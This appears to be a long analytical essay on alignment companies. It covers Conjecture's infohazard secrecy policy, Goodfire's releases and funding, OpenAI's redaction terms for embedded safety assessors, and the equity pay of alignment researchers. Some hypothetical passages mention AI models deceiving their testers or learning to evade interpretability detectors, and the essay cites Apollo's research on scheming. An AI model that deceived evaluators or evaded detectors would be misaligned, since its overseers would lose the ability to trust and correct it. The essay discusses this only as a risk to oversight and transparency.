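Conjecture expected some of its alignment research to produce ideas for more powerful AI, even if no one was looking for them. A company can publish such an idea later but can't take back a leak, which is a reason to start with too much secrecy rather than too little.

Conjecture used a simple calculation to explain why it kept secrets even from its own staff. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of keeping every secret, and they act independently, the chance that nothing leaks is *pⁿ*. For 30 people, that chance is 21% if each is 95% reliable and 74% if each is 99% reliable. If only five people know the secrets and each is 95% reliable, the chance is 77%.

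Written rules may also make secrecy easier for employees. Without them, an employee who refuses to discuss a project can seem rude or self-important. Conjecture wanted people to be able to refuse without being thought less of, and didn't want access to secrets to confer status. It recognised that secrecy could still isolate people, especially in a young company where many employees were immigrants and mostly socialised with colleagues. Isolated employees might also be more likely to leak. Conjecture therefore considered giving everyone at least one project that wasn't secret, and two employees volunteered as confidants.

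Conjecture also hoped that other laboratories would adopt similar rules. Two organisations can talk more freely if each knows how the other will treat what it hears.

### What the rules left unchecked

In the comments on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, a reader from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, objected that Leahy would know too much that nobody else knew. The reader predicted that Leahy would struggle to plan the company's strategy because he could not discuss all of it with anyone, and suggested that two people should know every secret.

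The same reader worried that a busy coordinator could hold up a project for weeks by being slow to say who might hear about it. The reader proposed deadlines, such as answering requests to share private work the same day and requests to add someone to a secret project within two days. Outside advisers might take months unless they also agreed to a time limit. Another reader noticed that requiring everyone's consent makes a secret harder to release as more people learn it. By Conjecture's own calculation, secrets that more people know are also more likely to leak.

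*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* argued that Conjecture employees who didn't know what projects existed could not judge the company's strategy, or tell whether it was adding to the risks it had set out to reduce. The critics considered the secrecy rules fairly standard, similar to those of hedge funds and classified research. They weren't sure how serious the problem was, because they didn't know how much Conjecture actually kept secret.

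The outside advisers would not have solved this, because Conjecture needed their approval only to make research public, not to keep it secret or to start a dangerous project. Nobody outside the company had to check whether secret work was any good. The rules did allow outsiders onto a project's list, so Conjecture could have shown the withheld details of cognitive emulation to a few independent researchers, as the critics suggested, without changing its policy.

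Conjecture's instructions on honesty helped outsiders only a little. If someone asked directly, staff were to admit that they were following a policy of withholding information and explain why. But Conjecture also advised them that it was usually easier and safer to avoid implying that infohazards existed, so an outsider who didn't know what to ask might never learn that the company had withheld anything. The rules were also much clearer about who should decide than about how much secrecy a given danger justified, which Leahy and the project leaders had to judge for themselves.

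Finally, the founders could abandon the policy whenever they liked, because they had complete control of the company and the policy was an internal document that Conjecture planned to review every quarter. Conjecture published it partly so that people could shame the company for breaking it, but outsiders can't easily tell when a company breaks its own rules about secrecy.

A change of ownership would be a harder test of Conjecture's secrecy. The liquidator of an insolvent company has to raise money for its creditors, and can sell confidential code to do so. A buyer might want that code for the same reason Conjecture hid it. Leahy, the one person who was supposed to know every secret, has said that the project is coming to an end and now works for ControlAI. It is unclear who is now responsible for the secrets.

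Few organisations seem to have adopted a policy like Conjecture's. Conjecture said, in an account the critics quoted in June 2023, that many people supported the policy in conversation but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one. Some may have adopted similar rules privately, which would protect their secrets but would not give other laboratories the public assurance that Conjecture had hoped would make sharing easier.

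### What Goodfire gave away and what it kept

Goodfire's first public statement on safety, McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* (23 December 2024), dealt with misuse of its product. It described the precautions the company had taken before releasing Ember. Goodfire had removed features linked to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, so customers could not turn them up. It also filtered what users sent to the model and what the model wrote. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed features, and Goodfire would consider each request.

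These precautions could stop a customer from steering Llama into giving harmful advice. They were not designed to address Conjecture's concern that a research result could help others build more powerful AI. Goodfire has more reason to consider that risk now than in 2024 because it wants to use interpretability to guide training. A method that gives developers better control of training could also help them make more capable models.

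On 10 January 2025, 18 days after McGrath's statement, Goodfire released its sparse autoencoders for two Llama models. Anyone could download them, and Goodfire's filters did not apply to people who ran them on their own computers. It is unclear whether Goodfire removed the harmful features before release. The added danger was probably small, because the Llama models were already freely available and people could retrain them to ignore their safety rules.

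Goodfire released the autoencoders but kept the service built around them proprietary. Someone who downloaded an autoencoder could study a model's features but did not get Auto Steer or the computing power needed to run the larger Llama model.

Many software companies likewise give away a component and charge for a convenient service that uses it. The release was valuable to researchers, but it probably cost the shareholders little and may have helped Goodfire find customers and recruits. The release doesn't show whether Goodfire would publish something that a competitor could use to take its business.

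### Did new money make the companies more secretive?

Goodfire has raised money three times, so it is possible to compare what it released after each round.

After its seed round in August 2024, Goodfire explained how its trial software worked and then released the Llama autoencoders. On 15 April 2025, two days before announcing its Series A, it published databases of the features it had found in DeepSeek's R1.

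Goodfire kept publishing papers after the Series A, including one on the new version of parameter decomposition in June 2025. It also shared practical knowledge that competitors could use. On 2 October it published lessons from using AI agents to do interpretability research, and in December it posted its guest lectures from Stanford. Its announcements about partners were less informative. For example, the one about Radical AI on 30 July described a plan but gave no results.

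Goodfire's Series B came on 5 February 2026, and the company closed Ember to the public the same month. On 25 February it published its method for recording the internal activity of a trillion-parameter model. In September Ai2, a nonprofit that releases the data and code behind its language models, described how Goodfire had used them to predict how a stage of training would change a model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and test fixes. Other researchers can check this kind of work because they can get the same model and data.

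Goodfire kept publishing research after both later rounds. The clearest change is in who can use its tools. Before the Series A, it offered software that any developer could try and autoencoders that anyone could download. Since the Series B, it has reserved its main platform for its own researchers and a few partners. The new investors may have encouraged this restriction, but low prices and ageing models were reason enough to close Ember.

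Publication dates are also a poor guide to how much a company withholds. A paper published a month after a funding round describes work done before the round, and a growing company can publish more and withhold more at the same time.

Conjecture's record shows no simple effect of new money on publishing either. It wrote its infohazard policy in the year it raised roughly $10 million, but that November it promised to publish its research sooner. Its most important decision to withhold research, on cognitive emulation, came in February 2023, and four months later the critics knew of no funding round since 2022. When it made that decision, Conjecture believed more strongly that other developers were racing dangerously and also had a greater need for something to sell, and either could explain the decision.

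### What OpenAI can keep out of Goodfire's findings

Client confidentiality became much more important for Goodfire in November 2026, when it agreed to work inside OpenAI as an embedded assessor. Its task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs, and it can publish some of what it learns. Under the programme's general rules, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

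Two months earlier, OpenAI had said it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. This was one of seven principles that Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers commonly allow such delays, since attackers can use an unrepaired flaw. The argument is weaker for a finding that a training method tends to make models deceptive, because other developers might be using the same method and would benefit from an early warning. It is unclear how long OpenAI can ask Goodfire to delay publication.

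Two of the other assessors have described their terms in more detail. Goodfire's terms may differ, but the terms they describe show what OpenAI has been willing to agree to.

Transluce has editorial control of its report but must show it to OpenAI before release. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other nonpublic information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would be far more serious for Goodfire, because it would be studying models still in training, which are unreleased. Goodfire might find the point at which a model began to deceive its testers but be unable to publish the finding unless OpenAI released that model.

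Apollo Research negotiated limits on what OpenAI can redact. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

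Apollo's contact with OpenAI employees is also restricted. NPR reported that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but a worried employee might not come forward if OpenAI will hear about it.

Under OpenAI's procedures for settling disputes over these matters, Transluce starts with its contact at the company and can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so at least some people outside OpenAI's management will see what the public can't. If Goodfire has no similar right, only OpenAI's staff may ever see its most important findings.

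Apollo Research has already used its right to describe the limits on its work. It called this right "meta-transparency" and considered it essential to the agreement. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Readers of Apollo's eventual reports will therefore know to treat a reassuring conclusion with more caution.

Even under these terms, readers would not always know why something was missing. Suppose Goodfire traced a model's deception to an unusual training method that also made the model much more capable. OpenAI could redact the method because it was a trade secret, because publishing it would help others build dangerous systems, or because Goodfire had promised confidentiality. All three reasons would be true, and readers could not tell from the redaction which one had led OpenAI to make it.

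### Comparing the companies' records

Elicit's record is easier to interpret, because much of what it withholds couldn't be dangerous to publish. As a nonprofit, Ought published experiments with disappointing results, such as the film-review test. Elicit gave no revenue figure when it announced either of its funding rounds, almost certainly for commercial reasons. It also released only part of its April 2026 investor update.

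The table compares the three main companies with Apollo. The policies of Conjecture, Goodfire and Apollo are formal rules or agreements, while Elicit's is a promise about its product.

| Company | Stated policy | What it has released | Known exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Keep a project secret if it might make AI more capable (July 2022) | *Simulators*, the polytope paper, the sparse autoencoder method and the 2024 roadmap | Kept the autoencoder code and most technical details of cognitive emulation |
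| Goodfire | Remove harmful features from Ember and consider researchers' requests to study them (December 2024) | Llama autoencoders, R1 feature databases and papers on parameter decomposition | Closed Ember in February 2026; OpenAI can redact or ask to delay findings from inside the company |
| Elicit | Let users check the evidence behind its answers | Supporting quotations in the product and part of an investor update | Gave no revenue figure with either funding round |
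| Apollo Research | Publish the methods, conclusions and limitations of its OpenAI pilot (November 2026) | Research on scheming and a statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot | Must leave out evidence that OpenAI redacts and employees' statements that nobody has confirmed |

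## Using equity to recruit alignment researchers

Alignment companies hire from the same small group of researchers as frontier developers, which pay high salaries and give their staff valuable shares. Unlike a nonprofit, a venture-funded company can also offer shares, although they may never be worth anything.

### What employers offer

Anthropic and Goodfire both advertise for interpretability research scientists, so their offers can be compared fairly directly. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* offered a base salary of $315,000 to $560,000 plus shares, and Anthropic had raised the range by June. Goodfire's *Research Scientist* offered much less, and the range stayed the same after the company's Series B. Goodfire's *Research Lead, Training* (2026) offered more for someone to run its model training. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, gave its pay range for researchers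 in *Member of Technical Staff*.

| Employer | Job | Advertised salary | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, frontier developer | Interpretability research scientist, June 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 | Yes |
| Goodfire, alignment company | Research scientist, 2026 | $200,000–$400,000 | Yes |
| Goodfire, alignment company | Research lead, July 2026 | $400,000–$600,000 | Yes |
| METR, nonprofit | Member of technical staff, spring 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 | No |

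Goodfire, which had raised more than $200 million from investors, offered its scientists less cash than METR, a nonprofit, did. The difference may be smaller than it appears, because METR advertised all its researcher jobs together, while Goodfire advertised for a research lead separately. Still, the lower cash offer is consistent with Goodfire's shares replacing part of the salary.

METR has had to compete with cash alone. In 2024 it advertised $158,000 to $365,000 for a research scientist. By December 2025, its listing for a *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* offered $250,000 to $450,000, and METR would pay $21,000 for referring a successful candidate. The job titles changed, so the ranges aren't strictly comparable, but the lowest advertised salary rose by about 58%.

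Equity greatly widens frontier developers' lead in pay. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), the shares Anthropic had promised to staff were worth $232.5 billion when it listed at $83 a share, or about $43.9 million for each of its 5,300 employees. At least 400 early employees have $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*.

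A researcher who joins Anthropic now cannot repeat those gains. For new shares to rise tenfold, Anthropic would have to be worth $15 trillion, while Goodfire would have to be worth $12.5 billion. Anthropic's listing may therefore help startups recruit, because it shows how much early shares can gain, and Anthropic can no longer offer early shares.

### How stock options work

Startups usually give employees stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now. A typical American grant works as follows:

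1. The board grants a number of options. The number means little by itself, so a recruit also needs to know how many shares the company has in total.
2. The board sets the exercise price, which the employee will pay for each share. It is normally the estimated value of common stock on the day of the grant, because a lower price can bring tax penalties. Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.91, so each was worth about $80 at the listing price.
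3. The options vest, meaning that the employee earns them by staying. Under the usual four-year schedule, a quarter vest after one year and the rest month by month. Someone who leaves after eleven months gets none.
4. The employee exercises the options by paying for the shares. Companies often give people who leave only about 90 days to do this.
5. The employee pays tax. With ordinary options, the US government taxes the difference between the share's value and the exercise price as income in the year of exercise, even if the employee can't yet sell. A favoured type, the incentive stock option, can delay the tax until the sale and lower the rate, but some employees still owe tax when they exercise.
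6. The employee waits for a chance to sell. A private company's shares have no open market, and the company can usually block a sale. Some companies let investors buy staff's shares before an exit, but many employees have to wait for the exit itself.

While the employee waits to sell, new funding rounds dilute the stake, and investors' liquidation preferences are paid first in any sale of the company. A stock-market listing doesn't let employees sell everything at once either. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after it reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore.

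Larger companies often grant restricted stock units instead. The employee receives shares on vesting without paying for them, so the units keep some value even if the share price falls. At its listing, Anthropic had about 1.8 billion shares promised through options and 1 billion through restricted stock units.

### What half a per cent of Goodfire might be worth

Goodfire has not published what its employees own, so the following example is invented except for the valuations and the money raised. Suppose Goodfire had 88 million shares before its Series B, and an early employee held options on 440,000, or 0.5%. The Series B investors paid $150 million for 12 million new shares, at $12.50 each. The employee's stake fell to 0.44%, but its paper value stayed at $5.5 million because the company's valuation rose from $1.1 billion to $1.25 billion.

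If OpenAI had bought Goodfire for the $5 billion The Information reported, each share would have been worth $50 and the stake $22 million. With an exercise price of $1, the employee would have paid $440,000 for the shares, leaving a gain of $21.56 million. At a 40% tax rate, she would have kept about $12.9 million. If Goodfire had sold 10% of the company in another funding round before the acquisition, her stake would have been worth $19.8 million instead of $22 million.

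Liquidation preferences would make no difference at $5 billion, because every investor would do better by converting to common stock, but they matter in a smaller sale. If Goodfire sold for $500 million, the Series B investors would take back their $150 million, since 12% of the price would be only $60 million. The other shareholders would divide the remaining $350 million, and the employee would receive 0.5% of it, or $1.75 million. Without the preference, she would receive $2.2 million.

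The same stake in a company that closes is worth nothing. If the employee had already exercised her options, she would also lose the $440,000 she paid to do so.

| Outcome | Invented chance | Gain after exercise cost, before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Sale for $5 billion | 10% | $21.56 million |
| Sale for $500 million | 30% | $1.31 million |
| Closure, or sale for $207 million or less | 60% | Nothing |

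At these odds, the options are worth about $2.5 million on average, or roughly $640,000 for each of the four years it takes to earn them. The most likely outcome is that they end up worth nothing, and more than four-fifths of the average comes from the 10% chance of a $5 billion sale.

At the midpoints of the advertised pay ranges, a Goodfire scientist earns about $94,500 a year less than a METR researcher, or $378,000 less over four years. For the early employee, a 2% chance of a $5 billion sale would make up the difference on average, even if every other outcome paid nothing. Someone who joined after the Series B might get a tenth as many options, say 50,000 at an exercise price of $4. That person would make $2.3 million from a $5 billion sale, so the sale would need about a one in six chance of happening to make up the same difference. Equity is therefore a much stronger inducement for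 the first few researchers than for later ones.

The calculation also treats a small chance of millions as equal to a smaller guaranteed sum. A researcher with children and a mortgage may reasonably prefer METR's salary even if Goodfire's offer is worth more on average.

### Did shares draw researchers away?

Goodfire has attracted several people who could work at frontier developers. It says its staff include founding members of the interpretability efforts at DeepMind and OpenAI, engineers from OpenAI and Google, and professors on leave. A professor on leave can return to a secure job if the shares become worthless, so joining is less risky than it is for someone who resigned.

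Tom McGrath's move is the best documented. He left DeepMind in late 2023 according to *Thomas McGrath*, his own short MATS biography, or in March 2024 according to Contrary Research. Goodfire did not exist on either date, so an offer of its shares could not have drawn him away. Goodfire's announcement says he believed that his life's work meant committing himself entirely to the company. It also describes colleagues who left startups and nonprofits they had founded, and an office that for months was a windowless room. Companies write such accounts partly to attract recruits, and McGrath was a co-founder, who would normally own far more than an employee. His choice is therefore weak evidence about whether an option grant would persuade a researcher to leave DeepMind.

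Nick Cammarata, formerly of OpenAI, is a better example of what a small company can offer besides money. Cammarata disputes the idea of superposition, while Anthropic says in its job advertisement that its interpretability team has focused on resolving superposition. Anthropic also says that it works as one team on a few large research efforts and values these over smaller, more specific puzzles. A researcher with Cammarata's views might find Goodfire a better fit whatever it paid, but it is unclear whether this influenced his decision.

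Access to models has usually been a reason to choose a frontier developer instead. An Anthropic researcher can study the internals of the company's best models, while Goodfire's researchers have mostly had to use models that other organisations released. Anyone who left a frontier developer for Goodfire gave up this advantage. Goodfire has since gained some of this access through its work inside OpenAI, which may help it recruit people who want both its freedom and a frontier model to study.

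Lee Sharkey joined Goodfire from Apollo Research, not from a frontier developer. Apollo was then a nonprofit and could not offer him shares, so Goodfire's equity may have attracted him, but wanting somewhere to continue his work on parameter decomposition would explain the move at least as well.

The departures from Conjecture after it adopted cognitive emulation also suggest that equity does little to keep researchers who dislike a company's new direction. If those researchers had options on the usual vesting schedule, someone who joined in April 2022 and left a year later would have given up three-quarters of them. But Conjecture had not published its employees' terms, and the researchers may have thought the options were worth little by then.

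People who leave alignment companies for frontier developers are harder to trace, because few explain their reasons publicly. Joe Carlsmith, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, explained a similar choice in unusual detail. He wanted to help design the document describing how Claude, Anthropic's model, should behave, and to learn how frontier development works after years of writing about it from a distance. He also wanted to work closely with people who might put the best alignment methods into practice. An alignment company could offer little of this, regardless of how much equity it granted.

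Carlsmith did not give money as a reason, and people seldom do under their own names, though they can be franker anonymously. In August 2026 Anthropic was reportedly asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety and its stock fell to zero. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that one candidate admitted on an anonymous forum to having answered that they wouldn't be happy. Anthropic would have little reason to ask if its leaders thought shares attracted only people who cared about the mission.

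Judging by the documented moves, equity probably let Goodfire hire researchers at salaries below METR's, and it may have made a risky job acceptable to people who already wanted the work. If 20 scientists each accept $94,500 less a year, the company saves almost $1.9 million a year, and its shareholders bear the cost through dilution.

### How owning shares can affect the research

Employees with shares gain when the company grows or attracts a buyer. The early employee in the example would have been $16.5 million richer on paper if Goodfire had accepted OpenAI's $5 billion offer. Goodfire declined, but staff who would have profited may favour accepting the next offer, even if the buyer would publish less of their research.

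Shareholding can also make researchers slower to report bad news. Suppose the employee found that Goodfire's way of training models also taught them to evade its detectors. If publishing this cut the company's value by 10%, her stake would lose $550,000 on paper, almost two years' salary at the middle of Goodfire's range. She might still publish, and researchers can have other reasons to keep quiet, such as loyalty to colleagues. But a METR researcher with the same finding would have no shares in her employer.

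Leaving to speak freely could be expensive too. If the employee resigned halfway through her vesting period, she would lose half her options. To keep the other half, she might have to pay $220,000 within 90 days, and perhaps also tax on a gain she could not yet turn into cash.

Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that holding equity could make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially, and that working among its staff could change his opinions directly. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares fall. Anthropic also agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. These precautions depend on savings and bargaining power, and a junior researcher may have little of either.

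Shares give staff a reason to care about the company's price but much less control over the company. An option carries no vote until the employee exercises it, and 0.44% of the votes would rarely decide anything. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a special class of employee stock that has no financial value but lets employees vote on certain limited matters. An alignment company could use something similar to give researchers a vote on changes to its mission, regardless of how much equity they own.

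Employees who become rich can later pay for research that no investor would fund. In the example, the $12.9 million left after a $5 billion sale is more than the roughly $11 million that donors gave Ought in total. In 2024 Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* offered staff in Britain a 3:1 match on donated shares, for up to half of their grant. An employee with a $10 million grant could have given away $5 million and had Anthropic add $15 million. Any such money from an alignment company would arrive only after a successful exit, and researchers might spend it on something other than alignment.

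### Are frontier developers' shares worse?

Defenders of alignment companies can reply that a researcher who refuses Goodfire's shares may instead accept Anthropic's or OpenAI's, which create the same financial interests on a much larger scale. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the average employee about $4.4 million, eight times the early Goodfire employee's loss. Anthropic's value also depends on selling powerful models, so its staff could lose a lot of money if safety concerns stopped a release. Goodfire's staff might gain from the same concerns, because more developers would want to inspect their own models.

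How much employees could lose by criticising their company also depends on how far a finding could lower its value and whether they can sell their shares. One researcher's finding could plausibly take 10% off the value of a small company that depends on a few methods, but it would hardly affect a company worth $1.5 trillion. If it lowered Anthropic's value by 0.1%, the average employee would lose about $44,000. Anthropic's employees can also reduce their potential loss by starting to sell their shares, while Goodfire's may have to hold theirs for years.

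The reply is strongest when the researcher would otherwise work for a frontier developer. It does not apply to someone choosing between Goodfire and METR, since METR gives its staff no shares. Even in that case the difference is one of degree, because researchers at nonprofits can buy AI companies' shares with their own savings. Carlsmith already owned stocks tied to the industry's success when he left Open Philanthropy.
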